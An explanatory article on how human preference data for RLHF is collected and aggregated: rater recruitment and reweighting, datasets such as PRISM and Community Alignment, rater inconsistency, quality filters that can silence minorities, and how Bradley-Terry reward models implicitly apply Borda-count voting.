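Once the data has been collected, the remaining option is to reweight it. The developer multiplies the loss on each rater's comparisons by a weight, so that every group counts in proportion to its share of users. If a group makes up 20% of users but only 40 of 1,000 raters, each of the 40 gets a weight of 5 and everyone else gets about 0.83. By the formula above, the 1,000 raters are then equivalent to 600 equally weighted ones. If only four of the 1,000 came from the group, each would need a weight of 50, and the pool would be equivalent to about 94 equally weighted raters. If the developer had recruited 200 raters from the group, all 1,000 would have counted in full.

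Large weights also magnify bad data, and no weight can help a group that has no raters. Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and who sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right in a big unweighted pool. But if this contractor were one of only four raters in a heavily weighted group, up to a quarter of that group's ratings could be random or deliberately wrong.

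### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets show how far better recruitment can go. For one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023, paying £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each world region similar numbers of participants so that a few countries with many active workers would not dominate. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the responses of 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived.

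The participants were born in 75 countries, and researchers have since used their ratings to audit reward models. But Kirk and colleagues report that the sample leans White, Western and educated, and that everyone in it speaks English. The two census-matched samples didn't fully match the census, and including them tilted the dataset towards two countries already over-represented in AI research. Participants' backgrounds also somewhat influenced the topics they raised, so when participants write their own prompts, a narrow pool may limit the range of questions as well as answers.

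Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe Meta's larger successor, Community Alignment. Its raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on education and country. They chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation, and for 44% of the comparisons they explained their choice in writing. Zhang and colleagues compare the dataset with PRISM and with Anthropic's older Helpful and Harmless data:

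| | Helpful and Harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Records who made each comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Raters in demographically balanced subsets | None | 473 (UK and US) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

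The Helpful and Harmless raters made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, but there is no record of who made which comparisons, so nobody can count them by person. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the average contribution per rater is close to the median, so a handful of people did not supply most of the data. Community Alignment's most useful feature may be its 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters, because disagreement about a particular pair of responses is invisible with one rater per prompt, which was also the norm for InstructGPT. Community Alignment's main limits are that it covers five countries, none in Africa or East Asia, and that only 2,215 of its 3,603 raters belong to the balanced subsets.

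### Responses that are too alike

Recruiting varied raters achieves little if the responses they see all give the same advice. In the example, if every response the model produced told the daughter to respect her father's wish, a rater who thought she should invite him to move in could only choose between two versions of advice they disagreed with, and the data would record their vote as a preference about wording.

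Zhang and colleagues found that this happens with everyday prompts. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a known dimension of values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. The analysis concentrated on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which run from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and from economic and physical security (survival values) to self-expression. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. People's choices spread widely over both dimensions in every country, but the models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models covered.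 When answering in Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% probably overstates the mismatch. People chose among responses written to represent opposite values, while the models answered without that constraint. The main analysis also excluded every case where someone chose the default Llama answer. Each person saw only about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, so some of the spread between individuals is due to chance.

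A second result doesn't depend on those choices. When a model produced four responses independently, as is usual, the set contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that reflected survival values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose having the model write all four together and instructing it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for those reflecting survival values.

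They also tested whether this difference affected what models learned in training. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o choose whichever response better fitted a given value, such as traditional ones, and trained two Llama models on the choices. With independently produced responses, even the original ones from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions on that value only slightly more often than chance. With negatively correlated responses, they won about 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show that the technique would serve real people better. It does show that adding more models is a poor substitute for asking one model for different answers. The technique is limited because the model decides what counts as diverse, and about four in ten sets still had no traditional response.

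### AI judges in place of people

A developer that uses a language model as the judge doesn't recruit anyone, so whose preferences are represented depends on whose judgments the model's resemble. That depends partly on the model's instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the GPT-4o judge was told to pick the response that better fitted a named value. On responses whose values the researchers already knew, it was right 80 to 91% of the time across the five languages. On a sample of ordinary PRISM responses, it scored 86% for traditional against secular values and 78% for survival against self-expression.

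Such differences in accuracy can themselves be unfair. Suppose two groups are each unanimous about a choice, and the judge reproduces one group's view 91% of the time and the other's 80%. The fitted score differences will be 2.3 and 1.4. The judge's lower accuracy for the second group will make that group appear less sure of its preference in the reward model, even though its members all agreed.

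These tests measure how well a judge recognises a named value, but not which answers it favours when no value is named. The best clue is how models write. If models favour answers like those they would write themselves, an uninstructed judge working in English would tend to side with secular, self-expressive raters. This is plausible but unproven, since writing and judging are different tasks. Such a bias could matter a lot because one judge can supply so many comparisons. If 8,000 comparisons from one judge were added to the 2,000 from the 100 raters above, the judge would account for 80% of the data. Counting the judge as one rater and weighting all raters equally would reduce its share to 1 in 101, but that would defeat the purpose of adding the extra comparisons.

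Some judgments recorded as human also come from AI. OpenAI's contractors must not use AI for their work, but one told Cox that people do so "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. The contractors who check others' work look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion, and are told not to trust AI-detection software. Nobody knows how many cases they miss. A group of annotators that looks varied could therefore be passing on the preferences of one or two popular chatbots. The rules forbid these reviewers to use even Grammarly and AI translation, so strict enforcement is hardest on people who work in a second language.

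## Does the rating task capture everyone's views equally well?

Recruiting equal numbers of people from two groups does not give the groups equal influence if the rating task records one group's views less accurately. In the case of the 82-year-old father, suppose half the raters are fluent in English and favour response A (respect his wish), while the other half are still learning English and favour response B (invite him to move in). Everyone feels equally strongly. The fluent raters pick A 90% of the time, but the learners have trouble following two long English responses and pick B only 60% of the time. The pooled answers favour A by 65 to 35, which gives a score difference of about 0.6. At β = 4, a policy that initially gave A and B equally often would then give A 92% of the time.

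The same numbers would arise if the fluent raters gave their real view on 80% of comparisons, the learners gave theirs on 20%, and both groups guessed on the rest. A learner therefore has a quarter of a fluent rater's influence. Hiring more people in the same proportions would make the 65% figure more precise without moving it towards 50%. The unfairness comes from the difference in how often the groups guess, since their votes would still balance if both guessed equally often.

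An audit would understate the damage, because a reward model that favours A matches 40% of the learners' recorded choices even though it contradicts all of their real views. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether people are guessing or have a settled disagreement, but asking the same people again would help. Learners who guess this often would repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time, while people with settled views would nearly always repeat theirs.

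### Why answers can miss people's views

Ratings may fail to capture people's views because the language is unfamiliar, or because raters are tired or short of time, like the postdoctoral reviewer in *Whose?*. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to ask whether raters' answers reflect preferences at all.

Some answers are non-attitudes, which people without an opinion give to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality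 rate", although the two mean the same thing.

A third problem, measurement non-invariance, arises when groups understand the same question differently. When raters are asked which response is more "helpful", one may look for information and another for emotional support. In the father's case, the first might choose a list of ways to make the house safer, and the second a reply that begins by acknowledging how hard the decision is. They could still agree about what the daughter needs to hear. A developer who mistook this for a clash of values might build a separate model for each group when a clearer question would have been enough.

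In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific picked one AI response from each of several pairs and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if they had picked it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After a swap, they praised the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

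This casts doubt on written explanations as a check on preferences, because people's explanations of choices they had never made were as long as explanations of their real choices and took as long to write. The explanations in a dataset such as Community Alignment may therefore usefully describe a response without showing that the rater's preference is stable. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since participants may have trusted the page.

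### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets. In PRISM, participants scored models' responses in their own conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted an inconsistency whenever one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the prompts, with a looser threshold for PluriHarms because nobody there rated the same prompt twice. They report that more than 5% of raters in each dataset showed large inconsistencies. The rates are much higher when counting pairs instead of people, at 55% of 43,933 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. Those rates overstate how often people contradict themselves, because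 two PRISM items with the same prompt can contain different responses, which may deserve different scores, and similar PluriHarms prompts can differ in how harmful they are.

A stricter search of PRISM found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. The researchers sorted the cases by hand:

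| Type of answer | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a response that agreed with a political statement |

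These cases show that raters sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often, because the search left out repeats that people had scored consistently. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes, partly because the researchers used the type of content to classify them. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values. Random scores for greetings waste money but are unlikely to override anyone's values.

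PluriHarms offers a test closer to the questions that matter for fairness. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be the same request in different words. On those three pairs, raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On the other four pairs, where one prompt seemed clearly worse, raters scored the milder prompt at least 15 points higher about 8% of the time. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters scored one reactor prompt 15 points above the other on average, so some may have seen a real difference between them.

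### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

The best-known numbers from the paper rest on another measure. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected if prompts were grouped at random

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those above it. Filtering out the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the difference between the two equal groups. The paper's abstract, however, presents the full 13.19 points as the effect of this filtering.

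The abstract also reports that filtering out the less consistent raters changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole pool, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters changes only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Some of these changes might be due to chance, since splitting the raters at random would also change the verdict on some borderline prompts.

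It is also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. PluriHarms mixes mild and severe prompts by design, so someone who judges each request by its severity could have a ratio near 1 without contradicting herself, while someone who condemns every prompt about a sensitive topic would have a low one. Filtering out the more lenient raters therefore removes noise if they are careless, but they may be judging case by case, and then it removes a point of view.

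Whether filtering is fair also depends on who the inconsistent raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, race, education, income, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio among 97 raters. In the analysis by Li, Mire and colleagues, ten of 13 traits significantly predicted the harm scores themselves, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variation. This is some evidence against large differences in noise between the usual demographic groups. It is little evidence about raters like the learners, because everyone rated English prompts on one platform. The opening example shows how unequal noise would cause unfairness, but nobody has yet measured how common it is.

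Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that the contradictions only reflect inattention. They reply that PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters handled clear-cut prompts sensibly. But a person can pass those checks and still lose concentration during 150 ratings. Another objection is that inconsistent answers can be informative, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some constructed preferences, but not when there is no preference to find or when answers depend on irrelevant wording.

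The objection they take most seriously is that models trained this way work well. The errors may be harmless in typical use, models may learn robust patterns despite them, or evaluations may share the same flaws. An experiment by Wu suggests that standard tests can miss a lot of noise. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of training comparisons reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

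### Removing noise without removing dissent

Developers can check a rater's answers against her own earlier ones, which shows whether she is consistent, whatever her opinions. They can also compare her answers with other people's, but a rater who disagrees with others may be careless or may belong to a minority. OpenAI made this second kind of comparison when it screened candidate raters for InstructGPT by their agreement with its researchers.

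The Dawid-Skene method, introduced in 1979 and still widely used on crowdsourced labels, makes this kind of check systematic. As *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) explains, it infers the true answers and the raters' reliability together. It can start from a majority vote, score the raters by how well they match it, recount the votes with more weight for reliable raters, and repeat until the results settle. The usual reliability score, according to *CROWDLAB* (2022), is the estimated probability that a rater agrees with the inferred true answer. In a simplified version with two options, a rater with reliability a gets a voting weight of

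ln(a / (1 − a))

Suppose 80 raters believe in leaving elderly parents their independence and 20 believe in taking them in. They answer 100 questions, and the two groups disagree on 40 of them. The 20 make no mistakes in reporting their views, while each of the 80 makes mistakes on a tenth of the questions. The majority vote always matches the larger group's view, so the 80 appear 90% reliable and the 20 only 60%. The method therefore gives each of the 80 a weight of 2.2 and each of the 20 a weight of 0.4. If another contested question then goes to five of the 20 and one of the 80, the one majority rater outweighs all five dissenters. The method gives the most careful raters the least weight because it assumes that every question has one right answer.

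Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found the same effect in a larger simulation with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority. As the share of divisive questions grew, Dawid-Skene and four other methods, including a simple majority vote, became worse at recovering the minority's true answers but remained accurate for the majority. Their alternative infers a separate answer for each group and measures each rater's reliability against their own group. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a successor to Dawid-Skene.

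The developer has to know the groups in advance. The method also assumes that each group has one true answer, so it can misclassify a dissenter within a group as a careless rater. It also needs enough ratings from each group. If one in five raters belongs to a minority and each question gets five ratings, about a third of questions would have no minority rating.

Agreement-based filters look worse when tested on real spammers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such methods, including MACE, on safety ratings from 123 people and a survey of 207 crowdworkers. Other checks had already identified the spammers in both datasets. The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the majority. On the safety ratings, removing only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of people worked best, and on the survey no filter identified spammers more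 accurately than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answer away from that of the genuine raters.

The filters fail partly because they look for random answers. Most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks "No" will agree with the majority whenever "No" is the usual answer, while a thoughtful dissenter will not. Dataset creators quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that majority voting can "stifle diverse opinions" and that quality filters had removed African-American vernacular. Pressure from publishers can make this worse. The paper notes that reviewers may ask for agreement scores and treat low agreement as a sign of bad data.

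Checking people only against their own answers is safer, but it still favours groups that the task suits better. In the opening example, dropping everyone who often fails to repeat a choice would remove most of the learners and leave a pool that favours A by about 90 to 10. Multiplying the learners' votes by four would restore the balance, but it would also give their guesses more weight. With 100 answers from each group, correcting for guessing would leave a margin of error of about 48 percentage points on the learners' true views, compared with 7 for the fluent raters. Translating the responses would be much better.

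### When both responses are acceptable

A standard comparison makes raters pick a winner even if they would be happy with either response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A rater who considers both dates reasonable answers must still reject one.

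The researchers let 20 Malaysians mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. For 41%, responses tied for the most support, so choosing one winner would have been arbitrary.

Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, which is close to the observed 79%. The figure shows that people readily accept several responses, but not that the rejected ones represent different cultures. Participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, though the paper gives only a few examples. In one, a majority accepted both a response with practical advice and a less practical one that interpreted a village proverb as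 a gentle invitation rather than an insult. Choosing one winner would have kept only the practical advice.

Forced choices can also hide a response that everyone would accept. Suppose 50 raters would accept only response A, while another 50 would accept either but slightly prefer B. A forced choice produces a tie, whereas asking which responses are acceptable shows that everyone accepts A and only half accept B. Acceptability ratings don't show which of two acceptable responses is better, but developers could ask both questions.

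### Could stress push everyone the same way?

Noise mostly weakens a group's influence, but working conditions might also push answers in a particular direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, but they have no direct evidence that this has happened. Evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses.

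More data would not remove such a bias, because its size doesn't depend on the number of judgments. If a fraction f of judgments comes from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of picking a given response by δ, that response's pooled share rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The score difference is only 0.12, but at β = 4 a balanced policy would give the favoured response 62% of the time. Shared conditions also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and answers within a team have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

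Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires a company's records. The other four concern models' behaviour. One is that validation increases most on prompts about grief or loneliness and little on neutral ones. They propose an audit that would collect at least five responses from each model to each of 200 prompts, including neutral controls. A first trial would compare three versions of one open model from successive stages of training. It would show whether the measures work, but not whether strained raters caused any difference between the versions, since companies may also make their models warmer on purpose. Developers could start with a simpler check of whether raters' choices drift during long sessions.

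### Asking better questions

Repeating items is the cheapest way to check whether people rate consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Reversing the order of the two responses when an item is repeated would also identify raters who always click on the left.

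Twenty repeats are too few to judge one person fairly. If someone's true rate of repeating her choices is 82%, her measured rate could easily be 17 points higher or lower. But 50 people with 20 repeats each would give the group's rate to within about three points. Repeats are therefore better for comparing how well the task works for different groups than for deciding whom to dismiss.

Developers can reword a question to test whether people respond to its substance. They can show different versions to different raters, which adds few judgments, or show both versions to the same person on different days. The versions must have the same meaning, so "accurate" can't be reworded as "accurate and complete." If answers change with the wording, the developer should revise the question before blaming the rater.

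A "no preference" or "unsure" option lets people say they have no view, and Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising its use. The result depends on how the developer counts these answers. Suppose everyone in the opening example used the option instead of guessing. Out of 100 comparisons per group, the fluent raters would give 80 votes for A and the learners 20 for B. If the developer discarded the other answers, A would lead by 80 to 20, which is worse than the original 65 to 35. Counting each of those answers as half a vote for each response would bring back the 65 to 35. Discarding those answers and giving the two groups equal total weight would produce an even split, but the learners' half would rest on only 20 votes.

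None of these checks detects people who consistently understand a question differently. Developers can look for them with differential item functioning, a test from psychometrics that compares people from different groups who otherwise answer alike. Suppose raters in two groups give a response the same scores for accuracy, warmth and practical use, but 80% of one group call it helpful and only 50% of the other do. The word "helpful" probably means different things to the two groups. Interviews with 10 to 20 raters can reveal those meanings, and the developer can then ask about each quality separately. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a full programme of such tests raises the cost of collecting ratings by at least 50%, so they recommend it for major datasets and high-stakes uses.

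## What does a reward model do when raters disagree?

Even if a developer recruits a representative pool of raters and records every view accurately, the raters will disagree, and the reward model must give each response a single score. Fitting those scores to pooled comparisons acts as a voting rule, though developers rarely choose that rule deliberately. It follows from the Bradley-Terry loss, and in the ideal case it ranks responses by Borda count.

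### The Borda theorem

For a given prompt, the Borda score of a response y is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn response z:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

Here z comes from the same source as the responses that raters compare. According to the theorem, when the scores minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

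The proof is short. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the average, over z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z). This is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y minus the win rate that y had among raters. At the minimum, a tiny change to a score has no effect on the loss, so the two win rates must be equal:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y) because σ is an increasing function. So one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score. (If the draw pairs y with itself, both sides count a tie as one half.) The fitted model gets each response's average win rate right, though it can be wrong about how often one particular response beats another.

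Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for RLHF. It doesn't require raters to follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it applies to people with settled and opposite views. But it does rest on these assumptions:

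- The developer has enough comparisons for the recorded win rates to match those of the whole pool.
- Both responses in a pair come independently from the same source, and a random member of the pool judges them.
- The best scores are finite. This can fail if a response loses every comparison, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores.
- The reward model can give each response whatever score fits best, regardless of the others.

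The last assumption is the least realistic, because a real reward model scores every response with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that are linear in fixed features of a response. These models can rank responses against the majority's preferences, even when those preferences are consistent and every pair gets equally many comparisons. They can sometimes rank one response above another that every rater prefers.

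Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. The options were numbers from 0 to 1, and an option below 0.8 was worth its number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth either double its number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable such as who was asked. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average value. Option 1.0 had the highest average value, but its Borda score was only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's, because half the time it was worth nothing. This result supports the mathematics, but a one-dimensional toy problem is little evidence of how closely a chatbot's reward model follows the Borda count.

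### Majority rule or compromise?

Researchers claim that this kind of averaging lets majorities dominate, and also that it favours compromise. These claims seem to conflict, but an example shows how both can be true. Suppose response A tells the daughter to respect her father's wish to live alone, B tells her to invite him to move in, and C tells her to find him a place in a care home. Sixty raters rank A first, B second and C third. The other forty think living alone is the worst option and rank B first, C second and A third.

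| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, respect his wish | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B, invite him to move in | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C, find a care home | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

If the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, B gets the highest score, 0.31 above A's, although most raters put A first. The model predicts that 42% of raters would choose A over B, but 60% did.

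Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and scores higher by ln 1.5, about 0.41, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. Economists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem.

With two responses, Borda count is the same as majority rule, and critics who start with disputes between two options find that the majority dominates. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of advice they depend on.

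With three or more responses, a response that most people find tolerable can beat the majority's favourite. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe Borda count as favouring consensus, and note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects to this outcome. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red wins by 7 points to 6 because nobody ranks it last. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the aim is to satisfy the most people or to avoid answers many dislike.

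The compromise effect helps a minority only if the majority is small enough and finds the minority's favourite acceptable. In the care-home example, B beats A only if A's majority is below two-thirds. If the sixty had ranked B last, the scores would have been 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and the forty would have got A, their worst outcome.

### Which responses did raters compare?

The developer can therefore change the winner by changing how often each response appears. Suppose the model that writes the responses produces A and B equally often and C less often. With the same hundred raters, B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses, and A wins if C makes up less. A developer who tunes the model to mention care homes less may make A win without meaning to.

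Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose raters compare A, B and k differently worded versions of C, all equally often. For A to win, its majority must exceed

(k + 1) ÷ (k + 2)

To win, A needs the support of two-thirds of raters when there is one version of C and 80% when there are three. So with a 75–25 split, A would win if the model wrote one care-home response and lose if it wrote three. Such repetition is likely because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, language models tend to give a few underlying answers in many wordings.

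*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicate responses and proposes a correction. The method represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It weights each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data, then multiplies each comparison's loss by the weights of both its responses. Near-duplicates divide one region between them, so adding another changes little. If the three versions of C together had the weight of a single response, the 75% majority for A would win again.

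The researchers tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With standard training, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates. With the method's weights, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the average scores.

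Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their case study doesn't show how common the problem is. Their proof also needs many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice each response may appear in only one comparison. Somebody must also decide which responses count as similar. If the representation placed "invite him to move in" close to "move in with him", the two would share a weight, though a father who wants to stay in his own home would think them very different. An odd response that nobody would want could also get a large weight because nothing else resembles it.

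*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* gives a reason to be cautious about changing the mix of compared responses at all. It proves that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the compared responses match what the model produced before RLHF. When they don't match, some loss of usefulness is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Reweighting towards unusual responses could create such a mismatch. The loss may be acceptable if the result no longer depends on how often the model rephrases itself, and a model that is very useful on average can still serve a minority badly.

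### What optimisation adds

Borda count determines only the order of the scores. How often the trained model gives each response also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, the starting policy and β. If only A and B are available and the starting policy is even, the odds of A after training are (60/40)^β, so A makes up 60% of outputs at β = 1 and about 88% at β = 5. If C is also in the comparisons and the starting policy is even across all three, B makes up about 82% of outputs at β = 5. When optimisation is strong, a small change in which responses raters see therefore greatly changes the model's outputs.

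Developers often use larger values of β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports typical penalty weights of 0.01 to 0.1, equivalent to a β of 10 to 100. An 80–20 split gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time at β = 10, and even a 52–48 split gives the slightly preferred response 98% of the time at β = 50. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, in the limit of large β, the model always gives the response with the best average rank, even if a majority prefers some other response to every alternative.

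These figures assume that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real training may not. But variety is also lost in practice. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for short stories about a doctor and a close relative, it often reused the same name for the doctor.

Amplification has the advantage of removing mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless data, and that other researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. But β applies to every prompt, so a setting that removes careless answers to factual questions also nearly eliminates the view that an ageing parent should move in with the family.

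### Labels by majority vote

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, a practice that predates today's chatbots. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have done this, treating disagreement among raters as noise. One of the works they cite for this, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021), argues for publishing individual raters' labels.

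In the care-home example, the developer would record A as better than both B and C, and B as better than C. A would then win whether or not C is included. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward learning on such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. A Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other head to head, therefore always comes first.

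Majority labels protect the majority from the effect of C, but they discard everything the data contained about the forty, because a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. They also amplify the majority's preference before optimisation begins. The fitted gap between A and B now grows past 0.41 until the penalty on large scores or the end of training stops it. At β = 1, a balanced policy choosing between A and B would give A 95% of the time with a gap of 3, compared with 60% with the gap from ordinary labels.

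Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF often behaves this way already, because usually at most one person judges each pair. Every recorded split is then 100 to 0, and a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists this result right after the Borda theorem, which can make the two look contradictory.

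In Xiao and colleagues' result, the "majority" is whoever happened to judge the pair. If a different random rater judged each of the three pairs, A would win both its comparisons 36% of the time and B would win both of its comparisons 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels would form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. So the result guarantees respect for the recorded labels but not for the preferences of the sixty raters who prefer A. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts would also tend to average these chance outcomes, which would again produce something like Borda count.

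### When raters vote strategically

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the sixty want A to win, but the compromise, B, wins instead. If 21 of them, just over a third, pretended to prefer the care home to inviting the father to move in, B's score would fall to 0.595 and the majority's choice, A, would win with 0.6. The forty could not prevent this, because they already rank A last.

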